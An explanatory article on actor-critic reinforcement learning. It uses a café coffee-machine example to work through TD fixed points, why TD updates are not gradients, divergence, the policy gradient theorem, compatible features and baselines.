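# Actor-critic learning: what a gradient-following actor optimises when a fixed-point critic steers it

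## The two parts of an actor-critic learner and the question of its goal

Actor-critic learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. An actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor chooses actions using a rule that it adjusts. The critic estimates how good each situation is under the current rule, and its estimates determine the direction of those adjustments.

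The actor takes small steps along an estimated gradient of long-run reward. The critic uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each estimate partly by using other estimates and settles where the corrections cancel on average. This process is not gradient descent on any objective function. Whether the pair maximises reward, as is often said, depends on how the two parts interact.

### The decision problem

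The standard model of the learner's task is the Markov decision process. *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Konda, 2002) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action.

Suppose a café has one coffee machine, which is either clean or dirty each morning. When the machine is clean, the owner always opens, earns 10 (in hundreds of pounds), and finds it dirty the next morning. When it is dirty, the owner can either open, which earns 2 and leaves the machine dirty, or close for the day to descale it, which earns nothing but leaves it clean the next morning.

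A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the owner tosses a fair coin on dirty mornings to decide whether to descale the machine. The machine is then clean on one morning in three, and the takings average 4 a day. This long-run average reward per step is called J. If the owner always descales a dirty machine, J is 5, and if the owner never does, J is 2.

Many textbooks instead discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Sutton and Barto (2018) show in *Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks without an end, a policy's discounted return, averaged over the states the policy visits, equals its average reward divided by 1 − γ. The two measures therefore rank all policies identically.

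The state value V(s) is the total amount by which future rewards exceed the average when the process starts in state s. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, work with costs and call the corresponding quantity the "disadvantage" of a state. With the signs turned round for rewards, it satisfies

J + V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, r is the reward and p the probability of the next state s′. The equation fixes only the differences between values, so one is free to set their long-run average to zero. Under the coin-tossing policy a clean machine then has value 4 and a dirty one −2.

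The action value Q(s,a) is the same kind of quantity for a state together with a first action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − J + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

On a dirty morning, opening has an action value of 2 − 4 − 2 = −4, and descaling has an action value of 0 − 4 + 4 = 0. Descaling is better by 4, although it earns nothing that day.

A learner does not know these numbers. It has a running estimate r̄ of the average reward and the critic's estimates V̂ of the state values, and after each step it can compute the TD error:

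δ = r − r̄ + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

The TD error is positive when the reward and the new state together are better than the critic's estimate for the old state, and negative when they are worse. If the critic's estimates are exact, the expected TD error after action a in state s is Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of that action over the policy's average behaviour in the state. On a dirty morning, the advantage is +2 for descaling and −2 for opening.

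### One step of learning

The actor's policy depends on a vector of adjustable parameters θ. In the café, θ can be a single number, with the probability of descaling equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half at θ = 0. The policy has to be random for learning by small changes to θ to work well. Konda points out that with finitely many states and actions the deterministic policies form a discrete set, so no smooth path leads from one to another. The critic has its own parameters v, which in the café are two numbers, one for each state of the machine.

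The example uses the simplest version of Sutton and Barto's algorithm for tasks without an end. It starts on a dirty morning with exact estimates. The step size, which scales each correction, is 0.1 for the critic and 0.01 for the actor and the average.

1. The actor draws an action from the policy. Say it is to descale.
2. The learner observes a reward of 0 and, the next morning, a clean machine.
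3. It computes the TD error: δ = 0 − 4 + 4 − (−2) = 2.
4. It moves the average-reward estimate by 0.01 × δ, from 4 to 4.02.
5. It updates the critic by v ← v + 0.1 δ ∇ᵥV̂(s). The estimate for a dirty machine rises from −2 to −1.8.
6. It updates the actor by θ ← θ + 0.01 δ ∇θ log π(a|s). The derivative of the log-probability of descaling is ½ here, so θ goes from 0 to 0.01, and the probability of descaling from 0.5 to 0.5025.

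If the coin flip had selected opening, the TD error would have been −2. The critic's estimate would have fallen to −2.2, and θ would still have risen to 0.01, because making a poor action less likely makes the alternative more likely.

In Konda and Tsitsiklis's variant, the critic estimates Q instead of V, and the actor multiplies the derivative of the log-probability by that estimate instead of by the TD error. The critic still learns values that the actor uses to adjust the policy.

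The café took no money on the day of the descaling. The actor's parameter moved towards descaling because of the critic's estimate that a clean machine is worth having. Sutton and Barto compare such estimates to what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Their everyday example is money, which people work for only because of what having it predicts. The critic thus supplies a signal at every step when the reward arrives late, and the actor responds to rewards largely as the critic has valued them.

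### Why join an actor to a critic?

The architecture goes back to *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), which used two adaptive elements to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart. Konda traces similar adaptive control methods to Witten (1977).

Konda and Tsitsiklis justify combining an actor and a critic by what each lacks alone. An actor-only method estimates the gradient of performance directly from simulation. In the café, this would mean using a fixed coin for some weeks, then comparing the total takings that followed each closure with those that followed each opening. Every later coin toss adds noise to these totals, so the estimates can have a large variance. An actor-only method also estimates a new gradient after each policy change, independently of the old ones, so Konda and Tsitsiklis say there is no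 "learning", in the sense of accumulating older information. A critic keeps this information, and as long as θ changes slowly, what it learned about the last policy is still roughly true of the present one.

Critic-only methods instead approximate the value function and pick the action with the highest estimated value. A good approximation of the values does not reliably give a good policy. Konda mentions counterexamples in which such methods fail to converge, and adds that even when they do converge, nothing guarantees the quality of the result. He also discusses approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and replacing it with the one that looks best. Each replacement is a jump from one deterministic policy to another based on an approximate evaluation. The process can end up moving among policies without settling on one, at a distance from the optimum that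 grows at most linearly with the evaluation error. An actor that takes small steps through a continuous family of randomized policies may avoid some of this oscillation.

Joining the actor and critic introduces bias through bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate towards a target that itself contains estimates. The TD error does this through the term V̂(s′). Sutton and Barto reserve the name "actor-critic" for methods that bootstrap. They exclude methods that wait for the full return and use a learned value only as a baseline to subtract, because such a baseline reduces variance without changing the expected update. Bootstrapping does change the expected update, and they argue that it alone introduces bias and a lasting dependence on how well the critic can represent the values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes actor-critic methods as accepting bias in exchange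 for lower variance, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) presents the learned action values as a way to get a biased approximation of the gradient, used because unbiased samples are typically inefficient.

### Fixed points, gradients and goals

The gradient of J is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the entries of θ, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. In the café it is a single slope, equal to 2/3 at θ = 0. A stationary point is a value of θ at which the gradient is zero. It need not be the highest peak, or a peak at all. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore say, in the earlier conference paper *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, that one cannot expect to prove that a gradient-based method converges to the best policy in the family, and that the most one can hope for is that the gradient goes to zero.

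For a given policy, a fixed point of the critic is a setting of v at which the expected update is zero. The critic in the worked example was already at one. On a dirty morning its TD error was +2 or −2 with equal probability, and on a clean morning it was 10 − 4 − 2 − 4 = 0, so single updates could change the estimates but the average update was zero. This definition does not require the critic to have maximised or minimised any quantity.

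A goal attribution is a claim that a learner, or the policy it produces, is best described as pursuing a particular objective. Such claims are easy to confuse because "the goal" of an actor-critic learner can mean any of three things.

The learner's goal can mean the objective in the designer's theorem. For Konda, this is J, the overall reward of a policy, considered over a family of policies. Once the designer has chosen the family, the optimisation problem is well defined. J is a goal in this sense before the learner takes a step, and it remains one even if the learner fails to optimise it.

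It can also mean the quantity that the update rule increases on average. With exact values, the café's actor has an expected update of 2/3 (before multiplication by the step size), which equals the slope of J, so the two meanings agree here. Suppose the critic is replaced with a cruder one that stores a single number for both states of the machine. The two value terms in the TD error then cancel, leaving r − r̄. With r̄ at 4, descaling now gives a TD error of −4 and opening gives −2. The actor's expected update becomes −1/3, and the probability of descaling goes down. More data will not help, because this critic cannot represent the difference between a clean machine and a dirty one. The actor's update now increases the expected takings of the dirty day alone, and J falls from 4 towards 2, even though the reward, the actor and the designer's objective are unchanged. In a larger problem, the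 expected update may not be the gradient of any quantity.

Finally, "the goal" can mean what the policy pursues after training. The café's policy, trained with the crude critic, ends up opening almost every day. This behaviour fits both the goal of maximising the day's takings and the goal of avoiding closing. Only a new situation, such as a day when closing pays more than opening, could show which description is better.

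Researchers who study trained policies construct situations of this kind. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests policies that steer a mouse through mazes towards cheese. In some mazes, but not others, reaching the cheese is equivalent to reaching the corner. The trained policies performed capably in the mazes where the two are equivalent. In the other mazes, the researchers rescored the policies with a substitute reward of +1 for first reaching the corner, and the trends in this score mirrored those in the true score. This is fair evidence for attributing to the policies the goal of reaching the corner, because it counts against the simpler explanation that they were incompetent.

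Other work identifies which of several known rules a policy most resembles. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares trained transformers with four candidate decision rules. Transformers trained on the reward for the final outcome behaved most like a rule that plans over all remaining steps, while those trained on a one-step reward behaved most like a rule that counts only what the next observation will add. Behaviour therefore tracked the training objective in these experiments, though a rule outside these four might fit better. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often an agent placed near two objects ends the episode at each one, then models these preferences as the product of policy-gradient training. All these attributions rest on observed behaviour rather than on the designer's theorem.

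The difference between the two parts causes trouble in the actor's update. In *Incremental Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues describe TD learning as estimating the value parameters and a stochastic gradient method as updating the policy parameters. Konda and Tsitsiklis nevertheless view the whole learner as a stochastic gradient algorithm on the actor's parameters. This view treats the critic only as a means of evaluating the policy, which is reasonable if the evaluation is accurate. Konda gives two reasons why accuracy is hard to establish. The critic would have to observe a policy indefinitely to evaluate it accurately, but the actor keeps changing the policy. A critic that can represent only a limited set of value functions can also make large errors, in which case it is not clear that the policy improves at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For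 Economics* (2026) credits Konda and Tsitsiklis with the first convergence proof for actor-critic algorithms with function approximation, and the proof depends on conditions that address both problems. The general question is whether the whole learner follows an objective when only one of its parts does.

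## How the critic settles at a fixed point

Suppose for now that the actor's parameters stay fixed. The policy and the environment then form a Markov chain, which moves from state s to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s,s′) and, over a long run, spends a fixed share d(s) of its time in each state s. This makes it possible to work out exactly where temporal-difference learning takes the critic, and whether it gets there by following a gradient.

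### The projected Bellman equation

Suppose the café owner adopts a three-day rota. The machine is clean on day 1, the owner opens with it dirty on day 2, and the café closes on day 3 so the owner can descale it. Then the rota repeats. The takings are 10, 2 and 0, so the average, J, is 4. If the value of day 1 is set to 0, day 3 has a value of −4, because its takings are 4 below the average. Day 2 has a value of −6, because the takings from days 2 and 3 together are 6 below those of two average days.

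A linear critic describes each state by a list of fixed numbers, the features φ(s), and estimates the state's value as φ(s)·v. The critic's update in the earlier worked example is the simplest form of TD learning, called TD(0). For a linear critic with step size α it becomes

v ← v + α δ φ(s)

where δ is the TD error.

For example, a critic with a single parameter w might estimate the values of the three days as 0, w and w. With r̄ = 4, the TD error is 2 − 4 + w − w = −2 on day 2 and 0 − 4 + 0 − w = −4 − w on day 3. The resulting corrections to w cancel at w = −6, so the critic settles there. The best fit to the true values for days 2 and 3, −6 and −4, is w = −5. The critic doesn't settle at this value because w appears in both the estimate and the target on day 2 and so cancels out of that day's TD error.

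Two operations describe this limit in general. The operator T replaces each estimate with the expected reward, minus J, plus the expected estimate for the next state:

(TV)(s) = R(s) − J + Σₛ′ P(s,s′) V(s′)

where R(s) is the expected reward in state s. The true values satisfy V = TV, which is the Bellman equation. Applied to a critic's estimates, T usually gives values that the critic cannot represent. On the rota it turns (0, w, w) into (6 + w, w − 2, −4), which has different entries for days 2 and 3. The projection Π then finds the closest values that the critic can represent, where "closest" means the smallest squared error when each state counts in proportion to d(s). Here Π averages the last two entries, which gives w/2 − 3.

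TD(0) settles where applying T and then Π changes nothing:

Φv = ΠT(Φv)

The matrix Φ has one row of features for each state, so Φw lists the critic's estimates when its weights are w. The critic settles where Φw = ΠTΦw, which is the projected Bellman equation. Here T is the Bellman operator, and Π projects its output onto the estimates the features can represent. On the rota, the equation becomes w = w/2 − 3, so w = −6. If the critic starts at the best fit, −5, applying T and then Π once gives −5.5, which is a worse fit.

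Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Average Cost Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that the average-reward version converges to the unique solution of this equation with probability 1. They require that the process can reach every state from every other, that no feature is a linear combination of the others, and that the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. They also require that no combination of features gives the same nonzero number in every state, because adding a constant to every estimate leaves the TD error unchanged, so the updates could not correct it. The crude café critic, which has one number for both states of the machine, breaks this condition, and its expected update is zero whatever that number is. They also assume that the chain is not periodic, which would exclude the rota, but they note that their proof does not need this assumption.

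The same analysis covers a critic that estimates action values. Konda and Tsitsiklis point out that one only has to replace the chain of states with the chain of state–action pairs.

### How λ moves the fixed point

TD(0) uses each TD error to correct the estimate for the current state only. TD(λ) also uses it to correct the estimates for earlier states. The critic keeps an eligibility trace z, a running sum of past features in which each further step back reduces a feature's weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

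z ← λz + φ(s), v ← v + α δ z

The limit satisfies the projected Bellman equation with T replaced by an operator that averages forecasts of different lengths. A forecast of length m + 1 sums the expected reward minus J at each of m + 1 steps, then adds the critic's estimate for the state reached. Its weight is (1 − λ)λᵐ, so a larger λ makes the target depend more on rewards and less on the critic's estimates.

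For the single-parameter critic on the rota, the fixed point is w = −(6 + 4λ)/(1 + λ). So w is −6 at λ = 0, about −5.33 at λ = 0.5 and about −5.05 at λ = 0.9. It approaches the best fit of −5 as λ approaches 1.

For discounted rewards, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* bounds the critic's final error by (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error its features allow. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 at λ = 0 and 1.9 at λ = 0.9. The journal version, *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter factor, (1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)), which gives about 2.3 and 1.1. In the average-reward case, the factor is 1/√(1 − a²), where a is a number below 1 that depends on how quickly the starting state's influence on the chain fades, as far as the critic's features can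 represent that influence. This factor also falls to 1 as λ approaches 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (2002) shows that the value function from discounted TD approaches the one from average-reward TD as γ approaches 1.

These bounds favour a high λ, but a lower one can have other advantages. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cite many experiments in which values below 1 speed up learning considerably. They also show that if the critic holds r̄ at a wrong value, the bound on the extra error can grow without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 1, the trace would keep growing in a task that never ends, so Konda and Tsitsiklis restart it at each visit to a chosen state. For λ below 1, they suggest giving the critic more features than the actor needs, to reduce the remaining error.

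### Why the expected update is not a gradient

Now give the critic separate parameters v₂ and v₃ for days 2 and 3, and keep the value of day 1 fixed at 0. This critic can represent the true values exactly, and its fixed point is v₂ = −6, v₃ = −4. Each day makes up a third of the time, so the expected updates, before multiplication by the step size, are

g₂ = (r₂ − J + v₃ − v₂)/3

g₃ = (r₃ − J − v₃)/3

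If g₂ and g₃ were partial derivatives of a single smooth function with respect to v₂ and v₃, their cross-derivatives would be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. But g₂ changes with v₃ at a rate of 1/3, while g₃ does not change with v₂, so no function has this gradient. Changing the parameters' units would not make the two rates equal, because the 1/3 would become another nonzero number and the 0 would stay the same.

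Following the update around a closed loop also shows that it is not the gradient of any function. The loop starts at the fixed point, then raises v₃ by 1, raises v₂ by 1, lowers v₃ by 1 and lowers v₂ by 1. If the update were a gradient, adding it up along the direction of travel would give the total change in the underlying function, which must be zero around a closed loop, but here the total is 1/3.

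Liu and Olshevsky (2020) give the general version of the argument in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, citing Maei (2011). The expected TD(0) update has the form B(v − v*), where v* is the fixed point and B is a matrix. In some problems B is not symmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any function. This symmetry test can rule out a gradient only when the critic has two or more parameters, because any smooth function of one variable is the derivative of another function. For example, the single-parameter critic's expected update, −(w + 6)/3, is the derivative of −(w + 6)²/6.

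The asymmetry comes from bootstrapping, because the target for day 2 includes the estimate for day 3, but the target for day 3 doesn't include the estimate for day 2. As Ollivier (2018) explains in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, a TD step moves an estimate towards its current target without accounting for the fact that the target will change too. Gradient descent on the squared gap between v₂ and its target would also adjust v₃ to bring the target closer to v₂.

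Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe each expected step of TD(λ) as a steepest-descent step on the squared distance to a target computed from the current v. Each step changes v and therefore the target, so they say that TD(λ) with λ below 1 "is not a true steepest descent method". At λ = 1, in the discounted case, the target is the true value function, which does not depend on v, so the expected update is gradient descent on the critic's squared error.

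### Why it converges anyway

Write x = v₂ + 6 and y = v₃ + 4 for the critic's errors on the rota. The expected updates become (y − x)/3 and −y/3. If the critic follows them in very small steps, half the squared distance to the fixed point, (x² + y²)/2, changes at the rate

x(y − x)/3 − y²/3 = −(x² − xy + y²)/3

which is negative unless both errors are zero. A function that changes in only one direction along every path of a learner is called a Lyapunov function. The squared distance is one here, although the update is not its gradient.

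Suppose v₂ is correct at −6 and v₃ is −1, which is 3 too high. Gradient descent on the squared distance would change only v₃. The expected TD update is +1 for v₂ and −1 for v₃, so a step size of 0.1 moves v₂ from its correct value to −5.9 and v₃ to −1.1. The squared distance still falls, from 9 to 8.42.

The same happens with any linear critic that meets the conditions above. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that replacing each state's value with the expected value of the next state cannot increase the mean square of the values, weighted by d(s). It follows that B is negative definite, meaning that (v − v*)·B(v − v*) is negative whenever v differs from v*, so the expected update points at least partly towards the fixed point.

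On the rota, x² + cy² falls along every path for any c greater than 1/4. With c = 1, an error in v₃ counts the same as an equal error in v₂, and with c = 100 it counts a hundred times as much. These functions all have the same best setting but rank other settings differently. The critic's updates are equally consistent with all of them, so they don't show that its objective is to reduce its distance from the fixed point. Writing down any of these functions also requires knowing the fixed point first. Any process that settles stably at a single point has Lyapunov functions of this kind, so their existence adds little to the statement that the critic converges.

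A better candidate is the squared distance between Φv and ΠT(Φv), which is zero only at the fixed point and can be defined without knowing it. A critic could be built to descend this function. Ollivier describes a related algorithm by Maei and colleagues (2009), which follows the gradient of an objective whose global minimum is also a fixed point of TD, but which requires second derivatives of the approximator. Such algorithms can share a solution with TD(0) and still use different update rules. On the rota, gradient descent on the squared distance would update v₃ with an extra term, absent from TD(0), that depends on the error for day 2.

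### Reversible chains and gradient splitting

For some Markov chains the expected TD update is a gradient after all. A chain is reversible if, over a long run, it moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s:

d(s)P(s,s′) = d(s′)P(s′,s)

The café example, where the machine is clean or dirty and a coin is tossed on dirty mornings, is reversible because a third of its transitions go from clean to dirty and another third go from dirty to clean. The three-day rota is not reversible because it goes from day 1 to day 2 but never directly from day 2 to day 1.

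Ollivier proves that for a reversible chain the expected TD(0) update is exactly gradient descent, even if the critic is nonlinear. In the average-reward case the function it descends is half of

½ Σₛ,ₛ′ d(s)P(s,s′) [ε(s′) − ε(s)]²

where ε(s) is the critic's estimate minus the true value. This quantity, the squared Dirichlet norm of the error, measures how wrong the critic is about the difference in value between one state and the next. Ollivier shows that it also limits the error passed on to the actor. With discounting, the function is a weighted sum of this quantity and the ordinary mean squared error, with weights γ and 1 − γ.

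This is a much better basis than distance from the fixed point for attributing an objective to the critic. The Dirichlet norm is defined using the true values, which exist whether or not the critic finds them, and the update is its gradient. Ollivier's proof also shows where the symmetry comes from. TD leaves out the terms in which the next state's estimate would change to match the present state's. In a reversible chain, transitions in the two directions are equally frequent, so the terms TD includes make up for the missing ones.

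The result applies narrowly, as Ollivier acknowledges. It requires every move to have some chance of being undone. This reversibility depends on both the environment and the policy, so one cannot generally check it from the policy alone. The main exception is navigation, where the learner directly chooses the next location among its neighbours. In other problems, estimating the missing terms would require samples of the transitions into a state and their rewards.

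Liu and Olshevsky extend the idea to chains that are not reversible. They call B(v − v*) a gradient splitting of the function (v − v*)·A(v − v*), where A is symmetric, if B plus its transpose equals 2A. They prove that the expected TD(0) update, with its sign reversed, is a gradient splitting of

f(v) = (1 − γ)‖V̂ − V̂*‖² + γ‖V̂ − V̂*‖²_Dir

V̂* denotes the estimates at the fixed point, the first norm is the mean square weighted by d(s), and the second is the Dirichlet norm. A splitting can point in a different direction from the gradient, but it makes the same progress towards v*, so proofs that gradient descent converges apply to TD with almost no changes. Earlier analyses guaranteed only the progress due to the first term, which vanishes as γ approaches 1. Liu and Olshevsky replace that lower bound with an exact formula containing both terms, which gives better convergence rates when γ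 is close to 1.

They describe TD as "on average, attempting to minimize" f, which is stronger than the theorem supports. With γ = 1, the rota gives f = (x² − xy + y²)/3, the rate at which half the squared distance to the fixed point falls. So f describes how fast the critic approaches its fixed point but does not determine the route. If the café ran its three days in the opposite order, f would be the same function of the errors, but the updates could differ. With v₂ correct and v₃ too high by 3, the expected update of v₂ is 1 on the original rota and would be 0 on the reversed one. Because f measures errors relative to the fixed point, a critic whose features are too limited to represent the true values will still be wrong about them when f is zero.

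### When TD diverges

The convergence proof for linear critics requires the updates to come from states in the proportions d(s). Training on-policy, on the states the current policy visits, meets this requirement. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009) recall in *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms* that some earlier combinations of reinforcement learning with function approximation had been unstable, and that on-policy sampling secured convergence for linear critics.

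Off-policy data, which comes from a different policy, can break the guarantee. Suppose the critic on the rota estimates day 2 at w and day 3 at 2w. If the days arrive equally often, w settles at −10/3. If only day 2 supplies updates, the TD error is 2 − 4 + 2w − w = w − 2. Starting from 0, w falls, and its target of 2w − 2 falls twice as fast, so each correction is larger than the last. The same happens whenever day 2 supplies more than four times as many updates as day 3. Updates from day 3 have the opposite effect because their target uses the fixed value of day 1, so the critic settles only if it gets enough of them.

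Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any sampling distribution that differs from the stationary one, there is a Markov chain and a linear critic for which TD(0) diverges. When states are weighted by d(s), neither the operator T nor a projection that uses the same weights magnifies differences between value functions. A projection with other weights may magnify them, and repeated updates then compound the effect.

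*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that unmodified TD(0) converges with probability 1 on off-policy data if the chains are reversible. The result requires an upper limit on the discount factor, which depends on how much the on-policy and off-policy chains differ.

Nonlinear critics can diverge even on-policy. Suppose the café earns nothing on any day of the rota, so all the true values are 0. Suppose also that the critic has one parameter, which moves its three estimates along a slowly widening spiral around zero. The TD targets push the estimates partly towards zero and partly around it. A linear critic with enough features would follow both pushes and circle in towards zero. The spiral critic can move only along its curve. If the spiral widens in the direction of the push around zero, the estimates move outwards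 without limit.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a smooth nonlinear approximator for which TD(0) diverges. They called the example somewhat contrived and presented it as a reason for caution with nonlinear critics rather than for avoiding them. They left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way. On a reversible chain, the expected update lacks the rotational component that drives this divergence. Ollivier concludes that a nonlinear critic will then usually converge to a local minimum of its error, though not necessarily to the best approximation it can represent.

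## How the actor uses the critic to estimate a gradient

The actor needs the gradient of J, but a converged critic provides only value estimates. The policy gradient theorem expresses the gradient in terms of the value function. It also shows how little of the value function the actor needs, and which critic errors don't bias the gradient estimate.

### The policy gradient theorem

Changing θ affects J by changing both what the policy does in each state and how often each state comes up. In the café with the coin-tossing policy, a small increase in θ causes more closures on dirty mornings, which contributes −1/3 to the slope of J. It also makes clean mornings more frequent, which contributes +1, so the slope is 2/3.

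The second contribution is hard to estimate directly, because it involves the derivative of d(s), which depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. The policy gradient theorem gives a formula without that derivative:

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)

All gradients here are with respect to θ. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a short proof. The value of a state is the policy's average of its action values, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), so the product rule gives

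∇V(s) = Σₐ [ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a) ]

In the definition of Q, the reward and the transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇Q(s,a) = −∇J + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) ∇V(s′). Substituting this and solving for ∇J gives

∇J = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s,s′) ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s)

This holds in every state, so it also holds when averaged over states with weights d(s). Over a long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the last two terms cancel. Writing ∇π as π ∇log π completes the proof.

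On a dirty morning in the café, the action values are 0 for descaling and −4 for opening, and the derivatives of the log-probabilities are ½ and −½. Two mornings in three are dirty, and on clean mornings the derivative is zero because the owner has no choice. The formula gives 2/3 × [½ × 0 × ½ + ½ × (−4) × (−½)] = 2/3, which is the correct gradient. It no longer has a separate term for the change in how often the machine is clean, because Q already includes the later consequences of each action.

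The right-hand side is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. A learner that follows the policy and knows Q can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) over its experience. Sutton and colleagues credit the average-reward formula to Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998) and extend it to the discounted return from a fixed starting state, where d(s) is a discounted count of visits to s.

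### The part of Q that matters

Write ψ(s,a) for ∇log π(a|s), which has one component ψᵢ for each entry of θ. Konda and Tsitsiklis treat functions of states and actions as vectors, with the inner product

⟨f,g⟩ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) f(s,a) g(s,a)

By the theorem, the i-th partial derivative of J is then ⟨Q,ψᵢ⟩. Any part of Q orthogonal to every ψᵢ contributes nothing to the gradient, so instead of Q the actor can use its projection onto the span of the ψᵢ, which is the linear combination of the ψᵢ closest to Q.

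The café has three such pairs, each occurring on a third of days: opening with a clean machine, opening with a dirty one, and descaling. In that order, Q is (4, −4, 0) and ψ is (0, −½, ½). The multiple of ψ closest to Q is 4ψ, or (0, −2, 2). It gets all three action values wrong, by 4, −2 and −2, but gives exactly the right slope, because ⟨4ψ,ψ⟩ is also 2/3. The errors for the two actions on a dirty morning are equal, so the difference between their values is correct.

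In a large problem, Q has many entries, one for every state and action, while the projection can be described with at most one coefficient for each of the actor's parameters. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore require the span of the critic's features to contain every ψᵢ, and features that meet this requirement are called compatible. They conclude in their conference paper that a designer should not choose the actor's and critic's parameterizations independently, since the actor's parameterization determines which features the critic should have.

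### Compatible features of a softmax policy

Sutton and colleagues reached the same result independently. Their theorem concerns an approximation f(s,a) of Q with parameters w, and it has two conditions. The derivative of f with respect to w must equal ψ, and w must be at a stationary point of the mean squared error, so that

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − f(s,a)] ψ(s,a) = 0

Subtracting this zero from the policy gradient formula replaces Q with f. The gradient is still exact, even if f approximates Q poorly elsewhere. According to a footnote, Tsitsiklis pointed out that f may have to be linear in ψ to satisfy the derivative condition.

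The softmax policy is the standard example. It assigns each action a feature vector x(s,a) and chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) = exp(θ·x(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(θ·x(s,b))

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

ψ(s,a) = x(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) x(s,b)

The compatible feature of an action is its own feature minus the policy's average feature in that state. The café's policy is a softmax with feature x = 1 for descaling and x = 0 for opening. At θ = 0 the average feature is ½, so the compatible features are ½ for descaling and −½ for opening, as used above.

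Suppose that the owner could also close at noon on dirty days, and that x is 0 for opening all day, 1 for closing at noon and 2 for closing all day. At θ = 0 the three actions are equally likely and the compatible features are −1, 0 and 1. A small increase in θ moves probability from opening to closing all day and leaves the probability of closing at noon unchanged. The value of closing at noon therefore has no effect on the slope at this point, and the critic does not need to represent it. At θ = 1 the features are about −1.58, −0.58 and 0.42. The probability of closing at noon now falls as θ rises, so the value of closing at noon affects the slope. Because the required features depend on the policy, the critic's features have to change as the actor learns.

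Konda and Tsitsiklis warn that for some policies the compatible features ψᵢ are close to zero or almost linearly dependent, which makes the projection ill-conditioned. If the café's owner descales on 99% of dirty mornings, the compatible feature is 0.01 for descaling and −0.99 for opening. The critic then learns its weight almost entirely from the 1% of dirty mornings when the café opens.

Compatible features average to zero in every state, because Σₐ π(a|s) ψ(s,a) is the derivative of a sum of probabilities that always equals 1. A critic built only from these features can therefore represent the advantages of actions but not the differences in value between states, so Sutton and colleagues describe f as an approximation of the advantage function.

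*Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) uses the weights of such a critic directly, as an estimate of the natural gradient. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the matrix with entries ⟨ψᵢ,ψⱼ⟩, so the resulting change in the policy doesn't depend on how the policy is parameterized. This gradient equals the critic's best-fitting weights. In the café, the ordinary gradient is 2/3 and ⟨ψ,ψ⟩ is 1/6, so the natural gradient is (2/3)/(1/6) = 4, the coefficient of ψ in the projection. Two of the paper's algorithms therefore add the critic's estimate of these weights, scaled by a step size, to θ.

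### The critic as a baseline

None of this requires a learned critic if the learner is willing to wait. The return that follows an action, meaning the sum of later rewards minus J, has Q(s,a) as its expected value. REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for tasks with immediate rewards or a single reward at the end of an episode, multiplies ∇log π by a sampled reward minus a baseline. In the present setting, the update is

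θ ← θ + α [G − b(s)] ∇log π(a|s)

where G is the sampled return and b(s) is the baseline. Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the action taken, given the state and the policy's parameters. Under that condition it has no effect on the expected update:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

A critic used as a baseline can be wrong by any amount without changing the direction the actor follows on average. Suppose that on dirty mornings the sampled return always equals Q. Without a baseline, the bracket times the derivative is 0 after descaling and 2 after opening, which averages to 1. With the true state value of −2 as the baseline, it is 1 after either action. With a baseline of 100, it is −50 after descaling and 52 after opening, and the average is still 1. The bad baseline would make learning very slow, but given enough data, the actor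 would still climb J.

The condition on the action is essential. If the baseline were Q(s,a), it would subtract the entire signal, leaving an expected update of zero.

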